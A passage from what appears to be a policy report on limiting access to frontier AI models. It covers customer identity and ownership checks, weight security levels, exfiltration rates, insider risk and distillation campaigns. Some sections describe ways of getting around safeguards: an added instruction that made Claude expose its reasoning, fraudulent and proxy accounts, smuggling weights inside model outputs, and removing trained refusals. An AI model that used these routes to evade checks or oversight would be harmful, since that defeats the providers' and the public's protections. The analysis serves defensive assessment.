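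An ownership test also misses some cases. It does not apply to individuals, and an owner can stay under a 50% threshold by holding 49%, although Anthropic's wording about control is broad enough to cover a smaller holder who runs the company in practice. When ownership runs through a chain of companies, the result can depend on the method used. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer. An assessor who multiplies the stakes gets 36%, and the customer passes. An assessor who traces control from one company to the next finds that the Shenzhen company controls the customer through the holding company, and the customer fails. Anthropic's announcement does not specify which method applies, so an inventory should record the whole chain to let an assessor apply either.

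### SK Telecom

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, lost its access to Claude Mythos although it appears to pass an ownership test aimed at China. The company announced on June 4 that it had joined Project Glasswing and gained early access to the model, according to Digital Today. Within days, the White House asked Anthropic to end that access.

According to the Washington Post, as summarized in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, the dispute began with a list Anthropic gave the administration of 111 organizations that were to get access. The administration approved them. Anthropic later told officials that it had granted access to about 50 more, but took several days to supply the names. During the delay, the administration began to consider export controls. The names included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of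 links to China.

Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. In that account, roughly 150 organizations joined the program in early June, not 50. The figures may describe the same expansion, since 111 plus 50 is about 160. In both accounts, Anthropic promptly revoked the carrier's access. Wired reported that nobody had threatened export controls at that point, which is compatible with the Post's report that officials were already considering them.

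SK Telecom does very little business in China. Tom's Hardware, citing the company's annual report, says the carrier earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people. In 2004, SK Telecom formed a joint venture called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. In 2006 it put $1 billion into China Unicom bonds, which later became a stake of about 6.6%, and it sold that stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion. Its remaining investment is in UNISK, valued at roughly $17 million in a 2025 filing.

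The security concern was reportedly about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose other companies have extensive interests in China, including in semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied the allegation. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* quotes the company as saying that nobody had confirmed the anonymous officials' claims and that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". Taken literally, the denial goes too far, since the company has seven employees and a $17 million investment there. But those links are weak evidence that Beijing could direct a company of this size, and the officials have not published any other evidence.

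None of the four tests captures the officials' concern. SK Telecom is located and incorporated in South Korea, and its parent is South Korean. Some of its employees may be foreign, but no report suggests that this was the problem. An ownership test checks who owns a company, but the officials apparently also considered SK Group's other companies, on the theory that a group with a lot to lose in China might give in to pressure from Beijing.

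That theory is reasonable, but it is hard to turn into a rule. The chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received Mythos access in the same expansion. If the group's Chinese interests were enough to disqualify SK Telecom, they should have disqualified SK hynix too, yet the reports mention a withdrawal only for SK Telecom. A carrier handles other people's communications, which might justify a stricter standard, but no official has publicly given that reason. Ownership tests also miss links through suppliers. LG Uplus, a rival carrier, uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its networks, though it told reporters that it had never applied for Mythos.

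An assessor could make the theory easier to test by asking narrower questions. Which employees have accounts, and where do they work? Can anyone at the parent or at a sister company see the results or give those employees instructions? How much of the group's revenue and property could a foreign government threaten? For SK Telecom, only part of the last question can be answered from the public record.

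It is also unclear how much this case contributed to the wider order. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* says the case and the reported flaws in Fable 5 together led the White House to lose confidence in Anthropic. Tom's Hardware treats the flaws as a separate dispute that led to the order. A single request had been enough to remove the customer, because Anthropic knew exactly who it was. On June 17, with Mythos still offline, Anthropic signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners.

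### What identity checks establish

Anthropic does not check the identity of every user. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, it told customers on June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, that it would introduce checks from July 8. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement in June that the checks would apply to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. According to Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, people may also have to verify their identity to reach certain capabilities or as part of routine checks.

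An individual shows a physical photo identity document, such as a passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These steps establish that a real person holds the document and that the organization exists. They do not necessarily establish nationality, because a driver's license is accepted. They also cover only the applicant, not every colleague who will use the account.

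OpenAI has had a similar system for longer. Wallstreetcn reports that since April 2025 organizations have needed a verified identity document to use OpenAI's advanced models through the API, and that one document can verify only one organization every 90 days. By June 17, 2026, some ordinary ChatGPT users were also seeing requests for an identity document and a live selfie.

Anthropic checks customers in the most detail when they want weaker safeguards for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, which it reorganized in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analyzing malicious software. Red Team Access is for organizations that test defenses by attacking them with permission, and normally allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for tests on systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic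 reviews each application with the US government.

Several of the program's rules deal with gaps in the inventory:

- **Shared credentials:** an API key is a code that lets software call the model, and it works for anyone who has it. Defense Access requires customers to replace keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not allow long-lived keys at all.
- **Added users:** administrators can add people after approval, but in the upper two tiers only from the team named in the application.
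- **Cloud accounts:** a customer that uses the model through a cloud company has to link its cloud account to a verified Anthropic account.
- **Customers' customers:** a security firm needs separate approval to use the program in its services. Anthropic does not yet approve products whose users can prompt the model themselves.

A cloud platform can limit what a model's provider is able to see. For example, Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings. The program normally requires this review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join for now.

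The program still relies on customers' word for some important facts, such as whether an organization runs background checks and controls its devices. The published requirements also do not include a nationality test for each user, so under an order worded like Lutnick's, Anthropic would still have to ask its verified customers which of their staff are foreign persons. Organizations in the upper two tiers could probably answer within days because those tiers cap the number of approved users, but Defense Access has no default limit for organizations.

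### Privacy, errors and evasion

The main drawback of these checks is that users must hand over information that is hard to replace if it leaks. SC Media lists a scan of a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a "facial geometry template", a set of measurements that a computer can use to recognize a face. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them and can look at the records, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data and shares it only where the law requires. SC Media notes that users have criticized Persona's retention policies and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic.

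Under the legal exception, a US court could order the release of a Frankfurt user's identity records along with the account. The identity check therefore increases the user's exposure to the US government, even as it lowers that government's own exposure.

No measured error rate is available for these checks. Anthropic says that verification can fail because of a blurry photo, an expired document, a wrong registration number or a technical fault, and that most people succeed on another attempt, but it gives no figures. Figures on failed attempts also would not show how often someone passes with another person's identity. A provider can measure that only by testing its own system with false applicants or by investigating accounts that later turn out to be hostile.

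Complaints from Russian citizens show how hard it is to judge an identity check from outside. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on the news site Meduza, describes the subscriber in New Zealand from the table above, who had a valid four-year visa. When asked to verify, the subscriber submitted a Russian passport, and the account was suspended immediately afterwards. People in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents described similar experiences.

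Anthropic's published rules do not make Russian citizenship a ground for suspension, and nobody has independently confirmed that it caused these suspensions. One user shared a message, also unconfirmed, that gave a large number of signals of policy violations as the reason. The timing makes nationality a plausible explanation, but people whose Russian passports caused no trouble had no reason to post about it. Settling the question would require comparing suspension rates after verification between holders of Russian and other passports, among users in the same countries with similar activity. If Anthropic does use nationality, its test is stricter than the one it publishes.

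People can avoid the checks by disguising their location, using someone else's identity, working through a company with a clean record, or buying access from a customer who has already passed. The fraudulent accounts that developers have used for distillation combine some of these methods. Each method defeats a different part of the inventory, so a provider gains more from comparing facts about a customer than from making any one check stricter. For example, a small design firm with a verified owner looks ordinary, but it becomes suspicious if its account sends requests around the clock from several countries.

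### What a good check does to a million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its check catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the non-hostile ones. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

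The check finds 900 of the 1,000 hostile accounts but also flags 19,980 innocent ones, so only 4.3% of the 20,880 flagged accounts are hostile. Innocent accounts outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, so even a 2% false-flag rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flagged accounts to be hostile, the provider would have to cut that rate to about 0.09%.

Banning everyone who is flagged would therefore be wrong, but the check is still useful. Among the accounts it clears, about 1 in 9,800 is hostile, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. Staff could review the flagged accounts by hand. At 15 minutes each, that would take 5,220 hours, or about a year's work for three people, which a large AI company can easily afford. The burden would fall mostly on innocent customers, nearly 20,000 of whom would have to prove who they are or wait.

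A second check helps if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm 810 of the 900 hostile accounts and wrongly confirm about 400 innocent ones, so two thirds of the accounts flagged twice would be hostile. But the number of hostile accounts missed would rise from 100 to 190. In practice, two checks are rarely independent, because a convincing false identity may get past both.

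The 90% figure also holds only if each hostile user tries once. If a group can open a new account each time it is caught, and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. OpenAI's limit of one organization per document every 90 days makes repeated attempts harder, since each new one needs another person's document.

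The risk from the 100 missed accounts depends on what their users want. Limits on each account would restrict how much 100 distillers could collect, but not someone who wants a single exploit. Catching 90% of hostile accounts therefore reduces the risk of such an exploit by much less than 90%.

Screening is far easier for a model with few customers. If one of 200 organizations is hostile, the same check would wrongly flag about four others, and staff could examine all 200 by hand anyway. This is one reason Commerce could approve named organizations for Mythos 5 in June, while a list of names was never practical for Fable 5. But even with a short list, people can disagree about what counts as hostile, as Anthropic and the White House evidently did over SK Telecom.

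## Where the model's weights are held and who could take them

Checks on customers work only while everyone has to use the model through the provider. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the provider sees no prompts, no classifier screens the answers, and there is no account to suspend. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. Stealing the weights is the most complete form of capability leakage, because the thief gets everything the model can do and the developer cannot take it back.

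Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have something close to Mythos 5, because the classifiers would no longer restrict its use. The only remaining safeguard would be the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model, and further training can remove much of that.

A thief also needs chips to run the model, but not many. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or about 500 billion numbers at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each could run the model for a small team. The November 2026 chip rule starts at about 750 H100s, well above the 16 in this example. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but an intelligence service looking for flaws in a few foreign networks wouldn't need to do that.

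### Listing the copies

A developer usually keeps several copies of a model's weights for research, for serving customers, and for backup. It may also have versions saved during training, compressed to run faster, or adapted for one customer, and a thief could use most of these. An inventory should record where each copy is, who operates the computers, whose law applies there, and who could copy the file. The inventory below is for an invented model.

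| Copy | Place | Operator | Law that applies | People who could copy the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Oregon | The developer | US | 60 researchers and engineers |
| Service for US customers | Virginia | US cloud company | US | 20, from both companies |
| Service for European customers | Frankfurt | German subsidiary of the same cloud company | German and EU, and US through the parent | 22, from both companies |
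| Backup | Ohio | Storage company | US | 5 |
| Dedicated copy for a bank | Osaka | Japanese operator | Japanese, and US through the export license | 15, all employed by the operator |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. It should include people who have no access today but could grant it to themselves, such as system administrators. If the operator encrypts the file, the column should also include everyone who can get the key.

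The worst-protected copy can account for most of the risk. Suppose the Osaka copy has a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year and the other four have a 1% chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.90, or 13.5%. Halving the risk at the other four sites lowers this only to 11.8%, while deleting the Osaka copy lowers it to 3.9%. Nobody has measured such probabilities for a real model, and the risks would not be fully independent, since one stolen administrator password might open several sites. But an assessor can ask which copy is easiest to steal and whether the developer needs it.

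### When a cloud company serves the model abroad

A cloud company may offer a model in its "Frankfurt region" without keeping the weights in Frankfurt. It can forward each prompt to a server in Virginia and send the answer back. The assessor therefore has to ask where the model itself runs.

If the model runs in Frankfurt, the weights are there too, and sending them there was an export. German courts can give orders to the operator, and local technicians can reach the machines. The US government can still pressure an American parent company, but if the operator is independent, the US government has to rely on the license conditions and the cooperation of the local government.

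A shutdown is also less final when a foreign operator holds a copy of the weights. In June, Amazon's cloud division cut off users of Anthropic's models in all regions. Such a cutoff ends remote access but does not by itself erase any weights, so the developer also needs any foreign operator with a copy to delete it and provide some evidence of the deletion.

Encryption helps, especially if the developer keeps the keys in the United States and can refuse to release them the next time a server starts. But chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard for protecting models against the strongest states. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centers and government. The draft notes that memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell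 chips still depends on the host computer's main processor, and that commercial chip makers do not count physical attacks among the threats they design against. That is a serious gap when the possible attacker is the government of the country where the data center is located.

### The five security levels

Most specialists now use a scale that originated in RAND's report. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The wording below follows the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

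| Level | Whom the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those attackers, though RAND claims only that this is plausible |

In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. She said this was not publicly stated anywhere. The estimate is one specialist's judgment, though her work brings her into regular contact with the labs' security staff.

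If she is roughly right, theft of the weights was a bigger problem than the June order reflected. Lutnick's letter named the military intelligence services of China and Russia, which belong at SL4 or SL5 on this scale. A lab at SL3 could not count on keeping its weights from them. The order could have made theft harder only by restricting foreign staff. Its other restrictions applied to customers, who never had the weights.

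Reaching SL5 would take years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's help. The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what a lab cannot add at short notice, such as secure buildings and better chips. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single facility and on a network with no outside connections.

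A model on such a network could not answer customers over the internet, so a developer might protect an unreleased model at SL5 while a public one like Fable 5 stays well below. An assessor should therefore ask for the level of each copy, not of the company as a whole. The evidence behind each level would be more useful than the label, including who last tried to break in, how long they had, whether they could use an insider's account, and how close they got to the weights.

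### How long copying takes

Weights are large files, so a developer can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data may leave. The time to copy them is

**copying time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate**

One terabyte is a million megabytes. At one megabyte a second, copying it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
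| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |

The calculation should use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. If a thief can compress each weight from 16 bits to 4 and still have a good model, the transfer takes 2.9 days instead of 11.6. The rate should be the total across every route out, since a hundred servers each leaking 10 kilobytes a second together leak a megabyte a second.

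Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. Limiting the rate of outgoing data pushes a thief toward the slower kinds. If data leaves at one megabyte a second and the security team notices after three days, the thief has about a quarter of the weights file, which is not enough for a working model.

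A server that answers the public has to send out a lot of data, and an intruder who controlled it could hide the model's weights inside ordinary answers. If the service sent out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model could in principle leak in a day. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose having a separate, trusted system check whether the model would have produced each answer. In their tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling, so the same theft would take more than 200 days. Frontier models are much larger, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on its own systems.

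The draft SL5 standard proposes a physical limit on how much data can cross the edge of each enclave, which would hold even if an intruder had defeated all the software defenses. Staff would move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. The limit would make it hard to train one model across several distant sites, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues list as an open problem.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a drive or stealing another copy from a place without the limit. It also does not protect small files. At 10 kilobytes a second, stealing the weights would take more than three years, but stealing a 10-megabyte folder of research notes would take 17 minutes. Checking the model's answers has the same weakness. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that this can slow bulk theft but cannot stop small secrets from getting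 out.

### Two incidents in October 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had security incidents that became public in October 2026. Neither company found that anyone had taken weights.

On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room in San Francisco. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on October 9. The room had no camera when the device was installed. According to the criminal complaint, other cameras showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to enter it. OpenAI added a camera to the room, which later recorded him checking behind the television. The company fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source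 code or customer data.

The engineer is charged with intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for treating the investigation as finished. The judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

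*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that AI agents run by Cathedral, a months-old security startup, got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. They did so under a program in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its security. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations.

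The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells a model that customers have to trust. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that the startup spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business software.

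If that is true, it is mildly reassuring about the weights, because Anthropic's own systems held up better than its suppliers'. But a few days of work by a startup is a much weaker test than a campaign by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also said its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests the monitoring missed the rest. An intruder who stayed quiet might have had longer to look around. Pay records and job offers could also help a foreign service decide which employees to approach.

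### What the staff know

Someone who overhears conversations in a company's conference room or reads its internal messages can learn a lot about how it trains its models, but little that would help them copy the weights. Staff know which data worked, in what order to train on it, and which expensive experiments failed. The draft SL5 standard lists both the weights and research that could help an adversary build a comparable model as assets to protect.

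A competitor that obtains this knowledge still needs chips, data and time to turn it into a model, so the harm comes later than with stolen weights. But the competitor can use the knowledge for every model it builds afterwards, while stolen weights go out of date. This kind of leak is also harder to detect, because a company can log who opens a document but has no record of what people remember from it.

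Prosecutors have brought cases over the theft of documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced an indictment of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets about AI. In *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the same office said that three engineers had conspired to steal from Google and other companies and had sent confidential data to places that included Iran. These cases make insider risk hard to dismiss, but they don't show how much more likely a foreign employee is to leak than an American one. That would require knowing the leak rate for each group, including undetected leaks.

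A real argument for treating foreign staff differently is that a foreign government can threaten an employee's family at home or invoke a legal duty to help it, and a private company has little means of finding out. The draft SL5 standard would sort staff into five levels of vetting and monitoring, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough without government help. Companies that cannot run proper background checks can use nationality instead, but it is a crude substitute.

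The effect of a ban depends on what the company does in response. Suppose 20 people can copy a model's weights, 14 of them American and 6 foreign. Each American has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, and each foreigner a 5% chance. These figures are invented and deliberately unfavorable to the foreigners.

| Rule | Chance that enough people are willing to steal the weights |
|---|---|
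| Anyone can act alone | 36% |
| Bar the 6 foreigners | 13% |
| Keep everyone, but require two people for any copying | 7% |
| Bar the 6 foreigners and require two people | 0.8% |

Even on these assumptions, requiring two people reduces the risk of theft more than the ban does, and the 7% figure is too high if two willing thieves in the same group might never find each other. Adding the ban still reduces the risk further, so a company that believed the 5% figure would have a reason to keep a few foreign employees away from the weights themselves, though vetting all 20 people would work better than relying on nationality.

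None of this supports barring foreign researchers in general, most of whom may have no way to copy the weights. A ban would not erase what they already know, and a researcher who loses a job in San Francisco may take that knowledge to a competitor in Beijing or Paris. The company would also immediately lose their work, including work on the safeguards, which was Rozenshtein's concern about the June order. Two weeks after that order, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from its restrictions on Mythos 5.

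## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A competitor without a model's weights or its makers' know-how can still copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version for customers. The dispute is about companies that distill someone else's model without permission. Because the copy is only partial, an assessor has to find out how much of the ability carries over, and the number of answers isn't enough to determine that.

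### How a second model learns from the first

A "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Developers start by choosing tasks, which should be hard enough that the student often fails at them. Good tasks are difficult to invent in the millions, and some companies have apparently used their customers' questions instead. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training.

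Next, the developer collects the teacher's replies. The most useful part is the reasoning, which a model writes out before its final answer. Anthropic doesn't show customers Claude's full reasoning, so distillers try to get Claude to reveal it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible part of the reply.

The developer then filters the collected answers, because a student model also learns from bad ones. The developer can run code against tests or have a model judge the answers. Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.AI, sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning step over ten days in June 2026.

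Finally, the developer trains the student on the replies that remain. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable. For a task x and a reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it reduces the sum

**loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …**

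where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the task and the tokens before it. If the student gave the teacher's next token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the chance to 80%, it adds only 0.2. Over many replies, the student picks up the teacher's habits of working as well as its wording.

A teacher can also help without supplying any text for the student to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The teacher may write the tasks or give the scores. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The resulting student may sound nothing like Claude, even though Claude's scores shaped its training.

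### Which abilities come across

Coding ability transfers well, and better with the full reasoning. Anthropic compared models distilled from Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that training on the complete reasoning gave a score of 80.4%, while training on summaries of it gave 71.8%. That is a real loss for the distiller, but a student model that solves over 70% of the problems has still learned, or already knew, a great deal. Telling which would require the same student's score without training on Claude's answers.

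In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. The report gives no figures for the second finding, and Anthropic has an interest in it.

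Safeguards do not transfer to the student model, according to the same report. This is probably because distillers want useful answers and discard refusals, so the student is trained on few examples of refusing.

A model's abilities are harder to copy when safeguards keep them out of its answers. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from Fable but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It says Zhipu's staff then switched to collecting these skills from Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

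Even when the teacher model answers as asked, copying its abilities may not work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. It adds that fitting the answers into a training process is itself a research problem. Two companies with the same ten million answers could therefore gain very different amounts from them.

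### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of accounts. The table gives Anthropic's published breakdown.

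| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically "safe" versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. But DeepSeek's requests included grading and step-by-step reasoning, which may be worth more per exchange than ordinary coding help.

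Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. Outsiders can check the product plans but not the request data, so they must take most of the attribution on trust.

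Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a shutdown has to come very quickly to prevent any copying. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before Lutnick's letter. That would have been long enough for a prepared distiller to start copying, though the model launched with strengthened classifiers against distillation.

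### Why limits on each account miss them

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which is unremarkable. An AI agent that fixes software for one honest programmer may send that many requests in a few days, since each step of its work can be a separate request.

The average number of requests per account also differed between the companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 requests each, while those in the other two campaigns averaged fewer than 600.

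Later campaigns varied even more. The figures below come from Anthropic's September report, except the first Alibaba row, which comes from a June claim by Anthropic, reported in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The last column is a ratio of the published numbers, most of which are rounded or minimums.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
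|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 850 |
| Zhipu, reasoning sent for cleaning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have interrupted Alibaba on its busiest day and slowed Zhipu, but it would not have affected the other three. It would also have restricted honest programmers whose agents send many requests. A distiller can get around the limit by using more accounts, since 24,000 accounts at 100 requests a day can collect 16 million answers in a week.

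Banning single accounts is also a weak defence, because the operator can replace them. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as they were banned. Similarities between accounts exposed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts had matching patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic also describes receiving variations of one harmless-looking prompt about data analysis tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A provider therefore has to group accounts that seem to have the same operator and apply its limits to the whole group.

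Grouping does not work when the distiller never contacts the provider. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries between ordinary users and Claude. The questions were real and came from many people with different purposes, so the traffic need not look like distillation. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges in the same way. Any count of what a distiller's own accounts extracted leaves out transcripts bought this way.

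The June export order did little about distillation because the campaigns since February had mostly targeted Anthropic's Opus models, which the order did not cover. Only one of the distillation cases in the September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

Forwarding customer requests also exposed China's own data to US jurisdiction. Anthropic says that a user probably linked to the Chinese military loaded surveillance footage records into what looked like Moonshot's model, and that DeepSeek passed on live credentials for a Russian government database. Those requests went to Anthropic, a San Francisco company that US courts can order to hand over records.

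### Objections to Anthropic's account

Lichtenberg's report in Fortune, published the day after the February accusation, includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Most of the published criticism comes from other people and concerns Anthropic's motives and standing more than its numbers.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes skeptics online who charged Anthropic with hypocrisy. In 2025, Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The charge is understandable and may matter to a court or to Congress, but it has no bearing on how much ability the Chinese companies gained.

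Two other objections matter more for an assessment. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, as saying that the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry" because distillation is standard practice across the industry. A company that tests Claude against its own model also sends many similar prompts and saves the answers. The second objection is that fake accounts and stolen payment cards are good evidence that someone is hiding, but people in China who simply want to use Claude also have to hide.

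Austin Horng-En Wang of RAND suggested in the same article that Anthropic might have gone public to build a case against selling more chips to China, because the timing matched a debate in Washington. Anthropic openly supports chip controls, and its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for them, which is a reason to seek confirmation from other sources. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity against their own models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They are also American competitors of the accused companies, so their reports are better evidence that distillation happens on a large scale than that it explains China's progress.

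### Four things an assessor could measure

Volume is the easiest thing to measure, but exchanges are a poor unit because one may be a single line and another a long piece of programming work. Exchanges also differ in purpose. Anthropic attributed over 3 million to Zhipu in the same ten days in June, but most of them went to cleaning up material the company had already collected. Reasoning tokens are a better unit because distillers want the reasoning most.

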